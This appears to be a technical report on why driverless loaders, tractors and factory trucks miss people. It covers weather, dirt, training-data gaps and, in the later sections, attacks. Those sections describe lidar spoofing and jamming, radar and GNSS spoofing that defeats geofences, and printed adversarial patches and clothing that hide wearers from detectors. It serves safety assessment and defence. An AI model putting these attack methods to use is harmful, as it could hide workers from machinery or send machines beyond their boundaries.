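Glare can erase detail from a camera image because each pixel can register only a limited amount of light, and everything above that limit looks equally white. A low sun behind a worker can saturate the pixels around him, and stray light inside the lens can wash out the rest of the picture. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the shaded side of his body turns black.

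In the dark, the camera needs a longer exposure, which causes motion blur. If an excavator swings at 60 degrees a second and its camera has 20 pixels per degree, the picture shifts by 24 pixels during a 20-millisecond exposure. A person 10 m away is about 57 pixels wide, so the blur covers over 40 per cent of that width. A 2-millisecond exposure would reduce the blur to about 2 pixels but collect only a tenth of the light. Lamps on the machine help with both problems, but they also light up any dust in the air.

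*Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) shows how much low light can impair detection. It compares an ordinary colour camera with an event camera, in which each pixel reports changes in brightness instead of the camera taking full pictures at fixed intervals. The test data contained 10,477 people, about 7,400 of them in low light. The data served as a stand-in for building sites, but scenes such as tunnel exits suggest that it is closer to road traffic. In low light, a detector using the ordinary camera found 38 per cent of the people, and the best one using the event camera found 69 per cent. For people who appeared smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, the figures were 3 and 30 per cent.

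Such small figures matter more for a fast tractor than for a loader, because a person appears this small in a wide-angle camera only when she is far away. The two cameras performed about equally well in bright scenes, but none of these scenes had a camera pointing straight into the sun, so they provide little evidence of how either camera would perform on the tractor at dusk.

Mud on the lens can be hard to recognise in the picture. A speck on the cover glass is too close to be in focus, so if it is smaller than the lens opening, it dims and softens a patch of the image rather than showing up as a spot. A splash larger than the opening hides whatever is behind it. The softened patch may be more dangerous because the picture still looks plausible, but the detector gives a worker in that patch a lower confidence score.

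Lidar windows get dirty too. In the wheelchair tests, partly covering the sensor had the largest effect, leaving 76.6 per cent of the returns. The risk depends on which returns are missing. If dirt thins them out evenly, a person nearby still produces plenty of points, but if it blocks one continuous quarter of the field of view, the lidar gets no returns from a person standing there.

### Radar and people beside metal

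The waves of a typical vehicle radar are about 4 mm long. Fog droplets and most airborne dust grains are less than a tenth of a millimetre across, so they scatter these waves very little. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and scatter more. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) modelled the effects of fog and rain on road-vehicle sensors and found that fog weakens lidar far more than radar, while rain weakens radar slightly more than lidar. Both results should hold for a tractor with the same sensors, because they depend on the droplets and the sensors' wavelengths. *A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery* notes that radar also works in darkness and direct sunlight.

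Radar has difficulty distinguishing a person from other reflecting objects. The echo from a small target weakens with the fourth power of distance. If a steel container reflects 1,000 times as much power as a person at the same distance, its echo at 56 m is as strong as the person's at 10 m. When the person stands right beside the container, the radar may not separate them by direction or distance, so the container's echo can hide the person's.

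Radar can also separate objects by speed, which helps if the person is walking. But a worker standing still has the same speed relative to the machine as the container and the ground, so speed does not distinguish them. Rough ground, kerbs and spoil heaps also return echoes, called clutter. Raising the detection threshold to suppress clutter also suppresses weak echoes from people.

Meltebrink and colleagues measured the detection areas of a radar and a stereo camera. Both covered 20 m² in total, but the camera's area was in one piece and the radar's was in several, with gaps between them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect circle, the radar's area scored 0.16 and the camera's 0.82. If a manufacturer stated only the total area, the two sensors would look equally good, although a person could stand in one of the radar's gaps.

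### Steam, shiny floors and welding in factories

A factory hall has no low sun and usually little dust, but other conditions there disturb perception. There are few published figures on how often these conditions cause a system to miss people, so a manufacturer has to argue from the physics or take measurements in the customer's hall.

Steam consists of droplets and scatters light like fog, but it comes in short, dense bursts. It may block a truck's view for two seconds as the truck passes a washing line. A polished or wet floor acts like a mirror. It can add an upside-down copy of a person to a camera image. It can also deflect a lidar beam so that no echo returns, or so that the beam hits a wall and the software places the echo below the floor. Shrink-wrapped pallets and bare metal deflect beams in a similar way. The wheelchair tests included crinkled foil and a retroreflective panel,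 and no scan lost all its returns from the area ahead. That is mildly reassuring for a factory truck, but it doesn't show that the lidar measured the foil correctly.

A welding arc is bright enough to saturate part of a camera image, and the camera's automatic exposure may then darken the rest of it. The arc also emits near-infrared light, which can raise the background level in a lidar. The arc's flicker makes both effects harder to correct, because the right exposure changes from one image to the next.

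Neighbouring scanners can produce false distances. If a pulse from another truck arrives 40 billionths of a second after the scanner sends its own, it looks like an echo from 6 m away. Such pulses rarely arrive with the same delay twice, so the scanner can ignore anything that does not reappear in the following sweeps. At 30 milliseconds per sweep, waiting for two more sweeps takes 60 milliseconds, during which a truck at 1.5 m/s travels 9 cm. This method would not filter out steam, which stays in place for longer than that.

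### Which disturbances two sensors share

The earlier example, with dust in one encounter in 5,000, showed that a disturbance affecting both sensors can cancel most of the benefit of the second. Physics gives a first idea of which sensor pairs have this problem.

| Pair | Disturbances that affect both | What the second sensor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | Dust, fog, steam, mud | Distance, and detection in darkness |
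| Camera and event camera | Dust, fog, mud | People in low light |
| Camera and thermal camera | Dense fog, mud | Warm bodies in darkness |
| Camera and radar | Heavy rain, thick wet mud | Detection in dust, fog and glare |
| Lidar and radar | Heavy rain, thick wet mud | Detection in dust and fog |

Cameras and lidar are often paired, but the combination is poorly suited to dusty work. *Mine-DW-Fusion* tested several camera-lidar detectors in an underground coal mine. Its own model could give more weight to the lidar in low light, but every model performed markedly worse in dust, because the dust weakened the laser beam and obscured the camera image at the same time.

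If dust is the only concern, radar is the better sensor to pair with a camera. *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) recommended combining radar with stereo cameras on farm machines for this reason. But radar is bad at detecting a motionless person beside metal, and cameras are of little use in thick dust, so the pair would still miss a worker standing still next to a skip in a dust cloud.

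A thermal camera records the heat a body gives off, so it needs no lamp. It works best when people are much warmer than their surroundings, which they may not be in a field at 35 °C.

The low-light comparison also shows that a second sensor may add little when both sensors miss the same people. The event camera's detector missed 31 per cent of the people, and the ordinary camera's detector missed 62 per cent. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 19 per cent. But the ordinary camera's detector found only 143 people that the event camera's detector missed, so the pair together missed about 29 per cent. One likely reason is that people who appear small in the picture are harder to detect with either camera.

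### People the network has rarely met in training

Even in clear air and good light, a network may miss a person because its training data contained few people like her. Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) tested this in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*. They recorded 19,700 indoor and outdoor scenes for search-and-rescue robots, using a lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera. They then trained each of ten detectors twice, once with all the data and once without the people lying down.

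They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed people and false detections. When people lying down were removed from the training data, the score of CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, fell from 23.8 to 0.1 for that group. Its score for walking people stayed at about 62, and its overall score fell only from 53.4 to 49.4. Someone who saw only the overall score would hardly notice that the detector had become useless for people on the ground. Extra sensors did not help, as the score for people lying down also fell from 18.4 to 0.2 with the team's own detector, which used all three sensors.

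Despite the different domain, the mechanism should transfer to machinery because it depends on what is in the training data. On a building site or in a field, a person lying down may have fallen or collapsed and be unable to move away. Training data clearly needs to include lying people, but the best score any of the detectors achieved with them included was 23.8, so more data of the same kind may not be enough.

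One reason could be the software that runs before the network, which in many lidar systems removes the points that belong to the ground. Otsuki and colleagues found that on rough terrain, one setting of the standard filter classified bumps as obstacles, while another classified rocks and other small obstacles as ground. A person lying flat is about as high as a small rock. If the filter removes the person's points, the network cannot detect them, however well it is trained.

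In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) examined the data that Gritt Robotics collects for its robots on solar building sites. Of 3,762 people in the filtered data, only 84 were kneeling, squatting or bent double. The share was just under 1 per cent in the company's own footage and 10.5 per cent in external construction images.

Part of this scarcity probably came from the company's own software. An automatic filter discarded examples of people whose joints it could not locate with confidence, which happens more often when someone is crouched behind a pile of material. In four checks, people in low postures passed the filter about a quarter to two thirds as often as people in other postures. Nobody had verified the postures of the rejected people by hand, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But it is plausible that the filter rejects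 low postures more often, so a company could film its sites for months and still discard many of the examples it needs most.

Agarwal and colleagues then measured the effect on detection in 200 computer-generated construction scenes containing 968 people. The detection rate was 54.6 per cent when the figures stood upright and about 17 percentage points lower when the same figures took up postures from the site data. Because kneeling people also appear shorter in the picture, the researchers repeated the test on 130 people with the heights matched, and a gap of 18 to 25 points remained.

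The detector was first trained on a large general collection of photographs, but the researchers adapted it with only 200 construction images. A commercial product adapted with more site images would probably find more people in both postures. The researchers counted a detection only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. Some of the people counted as missed may therefore have been detected with a less accurate box, and a machine might well have stopped for them.

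Crops hide the lower body first, and this seems to impair detection more than hiding the upper body or head. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analysed pedestrian detectors on road images. Hiding joints in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. On roads, parked cars usually hide the lower body. Waist-high maize leaves a similar outline visible, but its leaves have irregular edges and move in the wind, so the increase in the miss rate could be larger in fields.

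There is less evidence on clothing. Kurzidem and colleagues named protective suits as a likely cause of missed detections in their factory tests, and Otsuki and colleagues listed workers in high-visibility clothing among the things that road data rarely contains. Reflective strips return a strong lidar echo, but a narrow strip can fall between two beams. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) calculated that an orchard robot's lidar was certain to hit a 5 cm strip only up to about 3.6 m away, and confirmed this in tests. In the earlier example, a machine travelling at 3 m/s needed 3.75 m to stop. A reflective vest therefore helps a lidar detect people at walking pace, but it cannot be the main means of detection on a faster machine.

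### What artificial dust and rain can stand in for

Developers cannot schedule a dust storm, so they often use software to add fog, blur, noise or darkness, at several strengths, to clean images in which the people are already labelled. The person, posture and background stay the same, so any change in the detector's output comes from the added disturbance. This helps developers compare two versions of a network or find the strength of blur at which detection drops sharply.

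Dust may be easier to simulate in lidar data than in camera images. Goodin, Durst and colleagues (2013), in *A probabilistic model for simulating the effect of airborne dust*, found that the chance of an echo from dust can be predicted closely from the cloud's optical depth, which is its extinction multiplied by its thickness. Hadj-Bachir and colleagues built a simulator that reproduced their garage experiment well, but it assumed an even cloud of round particles, and they left uneven clouds and moving dust from tyres to future work. A loader on a dry site produces that sort of dust, with dense swirls and gaps through which a person can appear for half a second.

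Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so software that adds fog to a photograph needs the distance to each object, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. If the software adds the same amount of fog everywhere, a worker at 5 m looks too faint and one at 40 m too clear. Editing a finished picture also omits changes the camera would have made in real fog, such as a longer exposure. If the software alters only the picture, the lidar data are unaffected, so the test can't show what happens when dust affects both sensors.

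When Agarwal and colleagues replaced their original computer-generated people with new ones, still standing upright, the detector found about 17 percentage points more of them, a difference as large as the effect of kneeling. The comparison between postures is still useful because it used the same computer-generated people for both, but a recall of 54.6 per cent in such scenes does not predict recall on a real site.

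Real recordings avoid these errors but have other gaps. *RB-Dust* (2023) presents photographs of the dust from a working tractor, taken from a fixed frame that the tractor drove through. Compressed air kept the lens clean, so the pictures show real dust in the air but little of the dirt that a camera on the tractor would collect. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) describes climate chambers, which can produce fog or rain on demand, as part of French tests for farm robots. Meltebrink and colleagues object that chambers don't reproduce the combinations of weather that occur outdoors.

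Their own stand does, and it collected more than 6,000 measurements for each sensor over 250 days, but with only one type of dummy. The rescue recordings by Kramer and colleagues include people sitting and lying down, but no dust, fog or smoke. To find out whether a tractor will stop for someone lying in its dust, a manufacturer would have to record that case separately, with a dummy on the ground and the sensors as dirty as they are at the end of a shift.

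## False signals to lidar, radar and satellite positioning

Unlike dust and fog, which weaken a sensor's own signal, interference adds a signal that the sensor did not send. The software may then report an obstacle that does not exist, lose a real one, or compute the wrong position for the machine. Most research on deliberate interference concerns road vehicles. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reviewed attacks on the sensors of cars, drones and automated guided vehicles such as factory trucks, and found that 38 of 48 works targeted cars.

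### Who could interfere with a working machine

A thief who steals an excavator may carry a device that jams satellite positioning signals so that the owner's tracker cannot report where the excavator is. The jammer also affects every other receiver nearby, including one on a driverless machine, even if the thief does not intend to hurt anyone. In 2013 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a fine of almost $32,000 for an employee of a construction materials company who had used a jammer in his company truck to hide his movements from his employer. The jammer had disrupted a satellite-based landing system at Newark airport.

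A saboteur may have to stay outside the fence but can watch a machine for days and learn its route. The lidar studies of attacks on a vehicle's computed position assume this kind of attacker, who knows the route and often the sensor model but not the software. Sabotage by laser is probably rare, because it takes skill in optics and electronics and cutting a brake hose takes neither. Unlike a cut hose, however, a laser attack would leave no tampered part for an investigator to find.

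An insider with keys, passwords and the site map can shrink a scanner's protective field or move a boundary in the software. He therefore has little need for false signals, and better sensors would not stop him. A state that jams satellite signals across a region needs no access to the site and is not targeting any particular machine. Other machines can interfere by accident, as when two trucks' scanners pick up each other's pulses.

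The EU's new machinery law will require makers to consider foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, so they have to decide which attackers to design against. The likely harm matters as much as the attacker's motive. A phantom obstacle usually only makes the machine stop, but the machine can injure someone if an attack removes a real person from its sensor data or leads it out of its permitted area.

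### False and missing obstacles in lidar data

A lidar's receiver registers light of the right wavelength that arrives within a short window after each pulse, and a basic lidar cannot distinguish its own echoes from another device's light. If a false pulse is stronger than the real echo, the lidar calculates the distance from the false pulse's arrival time. A device that only repeats the pulses it receives cannot create points closer to the lidar than the device itself. To create closer points, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire.

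Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used false lidar points to attack the detector in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Adding points without calculating their positions failed because the device covered only 8 degrees of the lidar's view and the network did not detect an obstacle in them. When they calculated where the points had to lie for the network to report an obstacle, the attack succeeded in about 75 per cent of cases. This required full knowledge of the network, and they showed the effect on driving only in a simulator.

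*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explained why so few points were enough. A vehicle directly in front of a lidar should return about 2,000 points, but the networks could mistake 60 false points for one. They had learned that half-hidden vehicles return few points, and they did not check whether anything was hiding the rest of the vehicle. The team imitated half-hidden vehicles and fooled three types of detector about 80 per cent of the time, without knowing the detectors' parameters. Two defences based on the missing check reduced the success rate to 5.5 and 2.3 per cent.

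These defences may not work against a more capable device. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, injected more than 6,000 points, enough to draw a complete vehicle or person, so an attacker no longer needs the network to mistake a sparse outline for an object. But they could control the pattern of points on only one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16, which the two earlier studies had also used. Most newer models vary their firing time or code their pulses. A variation of 100 nanoseconds in firing time can put a false point 15 m from where the attacker wanted it.

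The same team found a cruder attack that needs no prediction. It floods the receiver with pulses, so almost every measurement registers a false pulse. The points that outlined a person then scatter to random distances. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise and says software cannot recover the scene from the point cloud alone. For a machine that relies on a learned detector, this attack is more dangerous than a phantom obstacle because it hides people. It can affect a sector about 80 degrees wide, which is 10 m across at a distance of 6 m.

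Until recently, the targets in lidar spoofing tests stood still or moved at walking pace. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes a device that tracks a fast car. Their removal attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 m away, roughly its braking distance. In a separate test, a car running the open-source software Autoware failed to detect a car-sized object and crashed into it. Otsuki and colleagues adapted software of the same name for their dump truck, although the versions and detectors may differ.

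### Wrong positions from lidar

Many machines also use lidar to work out where they are, especially indoors or under trees. The software uses a method called scan matching, which looks for the shift and rotation that best align each scan with earlier scans or a stored map. If a scan shows a wall that does not exist, the best alignment may be wrong, and the error can grow from scan to scan.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested lidar spoofing on a moving ground vehicle with three localisation methods that used lidar alone. It reports position errors of at least 4.2 m for all three, but that minimum holds only for the attack that removes points, which caused errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 m. A false wall caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 m. In simulation the false wall had usually caused larger errors than removing points, but the real spoofing device could fill only 8 to 10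 of the lidar's 32 layers.

In the simulations, a false wall shifted one method's position estimate by an average of 0.6 m when useful features lay all around the vehicle, and by 16.7 m when most of them lay within the sector that the attacker could cover. A hall with racks on every side resembles the first case, while a field with a single row of trees or a quarry with one steep face probably resembles the second.

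*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) found that factory trucks are less safe than *SLAMSpoof* might suggest. Scan matching discards pairs of points that are too far apart, but a false wall that moves gradually can pass this check and keep pulling the alignment in one direction. In simulated attacks along three routes, the share that caused an error of at least 3 m rose from 22.8 per cent with a fixed wall to 87.2 per cent with a moving one.

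Nagata and colleagues then recorded data in a feature-rich indoor space, using a sensor rig resembling a mobile robot, and the attack succeeded in almost every run. This is the closest published test to a factory truck, but it is weaker evidence than 100 separate drives would be, because the 100 runs for each method used recorded data with different random starting values. The rig also carried an older lidar, the VLP-16, and the researchers expect newer lidars to limit the attack.

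| Study | Vehicle | Lidar | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (2019) | Recorded road data, simulator | VLP-16 | False obstacle about 5 m ahead |
| Sun and colleagues (2020) | Recorded road data | VLP-16 | Device up to 5 m away |
| Sato and colleagues (2023) | None, lidars stood still | Nine models | Device up to 10 m away |
| Sato and colleagues (2025) | Car at up to 60 km/h | Three commercial models | Device up to 110 m away |
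| Nagata and colleagues (2025) | Outdoor ground vehicle | VLP-32c | Device up to 50 m away |
| Nagata and colleagues (2026) | Indoor robot-like rig | VLP-16 and inertial sensor | Not stated |

None of these studies used a loader, a tractor or a factory truck. Such machines would be easier to aim at than a car at 60 km/h, because they are slow and some repeat the same route all day. The attacker still needs a line of sight, which he may not have inside a factory hall. Dust would not necessarily protect the machine, because the attacker's light passes through it only once, while the lidar's own light passes through it twice and is weakened more.

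A position error of 3 m can put a factory truck in a walkway instead of an aisle. A separate safety scanner would still stop the truck for a person there, unless the scanner's settings depend on the truck's position. Some trucks switch to a smaller protective field at loading stations, where they have to drive close to a rack. If the computed position triggers the switch, a false position could shrink the field in an aisle where people are present.

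### Safety-rated scanners

No attack on a safety-rated scanner appears to have been published. Few researchers seem to have tried, so this does not show that the scanners are immune. They measure distance the same way as other lidars, so the same physics applies, but an attack can have different consequences.

Flooding a lidar with pulses hides a person from a neural network because the network relies on a recognisable shape, but a conventional safety scanner stops a truck on any reflection inside its protective field. Suppose the false pulses affect 50 beams and scatter their points evenly over 40 m, and the protective field is 4 m long. Each point then has a one in ten chance of landing inside the field, and the probability that all 50 miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. The truck would almost certainly stop, even if nobody was in the field.

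This advantage depends on the filter. A scanner set to ignore points that do not reappear in the same place, in order to suppress rain or another truck's pulses, may also discard the scattered false points. If the real echoes have vanished too, nothing would stop the truck. The scanner would also be at risk if an attacker could move every point to just beyond the field. This would require predicting the scanner's pulses, so a buyer should ask the maker whether their timing varies.

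### Radar and ultrasonic sensors

A typical vehicle radar sends out waves whose frequency rises steadily and compares each echo with the wave it is sending at that moment. For a stationary object, the two frequencies differ by 2RS/c, where R is the distance, S is how fast the frequency rises and c is the speed of light. The radar calculates speed from small changes between successive echoes. If another transmitter sends a wave whose frequency rises in the same way, the radar's output looks like an object with a distance and a speed.

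According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), many earlier attacks required precise knowledge of the radar's signal or synchronisation with it. MadRadar, a newer system, estimates what it needs while the radar is running, and can then add a false object or remove or move a real one. *SoK* (2025), a later review, notes that removing an object requires a signal strong enough to saturate the radar, and that the effect weakens with distance.

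The attacker still has an advantage at longer distances. The attacker's signal travels one way and weakens with the square of the distance, but a person's echo depends on a signal that travels out and back, so it weakens with the fourth power. If the attacker and the person both move from 10 m to 20 m from the radar, the attacker's signal falls to a quarter and the echo falls to a sixteenth.

Xu and colleagues list radar attacks on cars from up to 26 m away. Some used equipment costing more than $10,000, so a casual attacker is unlikely. Radars on construction, agricultural and factory machines use the same kind of waves, so the attacks should have the same physical effect on them. An attack that hides a person from the radar would be most serious in thick dust, where the camera and lidar may also fail to detect the person.

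Ultrasonic sensors also accept a false echo if it has the right frequency and arrives at a plausible time. The attacks that Xu and colleagues list worked on cars from up to 2 m away, so an attacker would have to stand beside the machine. They describe no ultrasonic attack on a factory truck. Accidental interference seems more likely than an attack in a factory, where leaking compressed air also produces ultrasound. A loud leak could mask a weak echo from soft clothing. That would be more dangerous than a false echo because the machine might not stop.

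### Satellite positioning and geofences

Satellite signals reach the ground at about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, weaker than the noise in the receiver. The receiver can extract them only because their pattern is known in advance. The patterns of the open civilian signals are public, and ordinary GPS signals carry no signature to show that they came from a satellite. Xu and colleagues explain that stronger false signals can make the receiver lose the real signals and follow the false ones. They cite an attack on car navigation that used a pen-sized device costing $223.

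For each satellite i, the receiver measures an apparent distance

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The three coordinates of x and the clock error make four unknowns, which is why the receiver needs at least four satellites. With more than four, it can check whether the measurements agree. If an attacker changes only one, they no longer fit together. If he changes them all to match a different position, the equations fit perfectly and the check finds nothing wrong.

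A geofence is a boundary stored in the machine's software. The machine brakes when its computed position crosses the boundary, so the geofence fails if that position is wrong. Suppose a farmer sets the boundary 6 m inside a hedge with a footpath on the other side. A tractor that needs 3.75 m to stop normally stops 2.25 m short of the hedge. If a false signal shifts its computed position 5 m back into the field, it stops 2.75 m beyond the hedge, on or near the path.

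The driverless tractors described earlier are acceptable partly because few people walk across a field during tillage, and the geofence keeps the tractors in the field. If a tractor leaves the field for a footpath, the learned detector may be the only protection left, and its makers may not have trained it for those surroundings.

Geofences can also cause unnecessary stops. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that made drones land by giving them a false position inside a no-fly zone. A saboteur who only wanted to disrupt work could use a similar attack to keep a tractor idle during harvest.

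False satellite positions can affect obstacle detection too. A vehicle moves while its lidar completes a sweep, which distorts the scan, so software uses the vehicle's motion to correct the distortion. Xu and colleagues cite a study of a road vehicle in which false positions disturbed this correction enough to make important objects undetectable. The effect should be smaller on slow machines. During a sweep of a tenth of a second, a car at 60 km/h moves about 1.7 m, while a tractor at 3 m/s moves 0.3 m.

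Farm machinery has already lost satellite guidance without an attack. Many tractors combine satellite signals with corrections from a base station or another satellite to achieve accuracy of a few centimetres. In April 2023, a fault on an Inmarsat communications satellite interrupted these corrections for farmers in Australia and New Zealand. In May 2024, a solar storm disrupted guidance in the American Midwest during planting, and one John Deere dealer there warned customers that faulty corrections were causing large shifts in the field. Faulty corrections are more worrying than missing ones for driverless machines, because a tractor can stop when its corrections disappear but may carry on with wrong ones.

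Military jamming can also affect civilians. In 2024, interference with satellite navigation led Finnair to suspend flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month. Tractors nearby use the same satellites, but aircraft are much more exposed to distant jammers. A plane at an altitude of 10 km has a radio line of sight to transmitters on the ground more than 400 km away. For a tractor antenna 3 m high and a jammer on a 30 m mast, the limit is about 30 km over flat ground. The risk to most farms is therefore lower than pilots' reports suggest, except near a front line or a jammer.

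### Coded pulses and their limits

Varying a lidar's firing time stops an attacker from making it detect a chosen false shape, but not from flooding its receiver with pulses. When Sato and colleagues fired random pulses at four lidars that vary their firing time, they created 28 false points on one model and 19,182 on another. Because the protection varies so widely, a buyer can learn little from a data sheet that lists "interference protection".

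In pulse fingerprinting, the lidar sends two pulses with a changing interval between them and accepts only echoes with the same interval. This works well against the original flooding attack, but if the attacker sends enough false pulses, some pairs will match by chance. Sato and colleagues increased the number of false pulses and removed over 96 per cent of the points within a sector 20 degrees wide. At 6 m this sector is about 2.1 m across, which is wide enough to hide a person. A longer sequence of pulses would be harder to match, but it needs either more laser light, which can endanger eyes, or weaker pulses, which shorten the range.

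Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose also varying the relative strength of the two pulses. Both pulses travel the same path and hit the same target, so they weaken equally and their ratio stays the same. With a pedestrian 40 m away, their prototype measured 73 per cent of points correctly under attack, compared with none without the coding. This is promising, but the test was indoors, and the team applied the strength check afterwards to data from two separate scans. The method also does not cover an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses.

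An attacker who uses a mirror does not need to match the code, because the false points come from the lidar's own light. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) placed a moving mirror beside a route and caused position errors of up to 6.03 m on a modern car lidar with pulse fingerprinting. Fixed routes make this easier, because the attacker can plan where to put the mirror. A swinging glass door beside a factory aisle could create similar false points by accident, though probably with less effect. Mirrors fall between false signals and deceptive objects such as printed patterns, which exploit the detector rather than the distance measurement.

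### Signed satellite signals and motion sensors

The European satellite system Galileo has offered signed navigation messages since 2025. A receiver that supports them can check that a message came from Galileo, so an attacker can no longer forge one. But the receiver also needs each signal's arrival time to calculate its position, and the signature does not authenticate that time. An attacker can receive genuine signed signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. If the attacker delays them all equally, the delay appears only in the clock error b, and the tractor's receiver calculates the position of the attacker's receiving antenna instead of its own. Signatures do not help against jamming either.

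Wheel-speed and inertial sensors measure the machine's own movement, so false laser pulses and satellite signals do not affect them. *D-SLAMSpoof*, by Nagata and colleagues, describes a detector that compares the direction and speed calculated from lidar with those from these motion sensors. If the difference is too large, the vehicle ignores the lidar position and continues on the motion sensors alone. Consistency checks between other sensors work the same way.

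Nagata and colleagues report that, in simulation, 96 per cent of the detector's alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96) and it found 97 per cent of what it should have found (a recall of 0.97). They say the settings are hard to choose for an unknown route.

The precision would also be much lower on a site where attacks are rare. If half the measurements in the test came from attacks, the detector raised a false alarm for about 4 per cent of the normal ones. At that rate, if attacks affected only one measurement in 10,000, roughly one alarm in 400 would be genuine. Operators who saw hundreds of false alarms for every attack would probably turn the detector off.

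Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but let an attacker shift the position further without being detected. Wheels slip on soft ground, so a tractor whose wheels indicate 3 m/s may be moving at 2.7 m/s. If the detector tolerates a difference of 0.3 m/s to allow for this, an attacker who stays just below the limit can shift the position by almost 18 m in a minute. Wheel slip does not affect inertial sensors, but their errors build up over time. Xu and colleagues also describe attacks that disturb these sensors with loud sound, which is easy to notice in a quiet place but less so beside a working excavator.

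Most of these machines can stop after an alarm, whereas a car in traffic may have to keep moving. They need the motion sensors only for the few seconds before standstill, so errors have little time to build up. The greater risk is a slow shift in the measured position that never triggers the alarm. The margin inside a geofence therefore has to cover the stopping distance plus the largest shift that can go unnoticed. If an 18 m shift can go unnoticed, the 6 m margin at the hedge is too small.

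## Objects and images made to deceive the detector

An attacker can deceive a camera without a transmitter by printing a pattern on a shirt that makes the network score its wearer below the detection threshold. Unlike a kneeling worker, who can get a low score by chance, the attacker has searched for the pattern that lowers the score most.

### How an attacker finds a pattern

Some attacks change every pixel of an image too slightly for people to notice. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out that nobody can do this in the physical world. An attacker on a building site has to change an object in front of the camera instead. He can alter only part of the scene but can use any colour his printer can produce.

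His search is an optimisation problem:

p* = arg min E[s(x, T(p))], for p in P

Here p is the pattern, and P is the set of printable patterns that fit on the permitted area. The scene x contains a person, and T renders the pattern as it would look from a random angle and distance in random light. The score s is the highest "person" score the detector gives to any box, and E is the average over all scenes and viewing conditions.

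The average matters because the person and the machine both move. Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's score to 0.05 from the front but only to 0.85 from the side, and another lowers it to 0.3 from both. At a threshold of 0.5, the first pattern hides the person only from the front, while the second hides them from both directions. The second has the lower average, so the search selects it.

An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how a small change in each colour would alter the score, and use this to improve the pattern step by step. Without a copy, the attacker has to develop the pattern on a similar network and hope it also works on the real one.

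### Patches and clothing

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé hid people from a detector with a pattern on a small cardboard plate held in front of the body. They believed they were the first to do this with people, whose appearance varies a lot. Flat patches still work only over a narrow range of distances and angles. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its printed patch worked best from the front at 1 to 1.5 m, and less well from 30 degrees to either side.

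Clothing covers more of the body and works from more directions. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed a shirt and trousers with an adversarial pattern and filmed two people wearing them while turning in circles 4 m from a camera. Faster R-CNN, an older but widely used detector, missed the wearers in 96 per cent of the images. The clothes worked least well from the side, where less of the pattern is visible.

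The percentages are consistent with a total of 128 images, which would provide far less evidence than 128 separate encounters. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the detector reported a person but placed the box badly, although a machine might have stopped for some of those boxes.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, tested newer detectors. They made camouflage clothing from small tiles and optimised both the tiles and their arrangement. In the physical test, from most angles, the clothing hid its wearer from the detector in more than 90 per cent of images, but the main paper does not state which detector was used or at what distance. They measured the effect of distance only on a computer-generated person in front of road scenes.

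| Distance | Hidden by optimised camouflage | Hidden by random camouflage | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79.1 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 70.4 |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 62.9 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 41.7 |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 28.6 |

More than half of the successes at 9 m might therefore have happened with random camouflage too. Testers need this comparison because a patch can work simply by covering the person, as the HEART library's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks* warns. In another digital test by Wang and colleagues, a patch made with the 2019 method hid 12.6 per cent of people from the detector YOLOv5, compared with 12.8 per cent for random camouflage.

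Changing the detector also makes attacks less successful, by amounts that vary widely. Camouflage that Wang and colleagues optimised for YOLOv8 hid 97 per cent of people from the detector FCOS, 76 per cent from YOLOv5 and 63 per cent from YOLO26, released in 2026. They chose these figures as examples of good transfer, so other combinations may do worse. Existing patches failed on most of the road-sign images in the *REAP* benchmark (2023).

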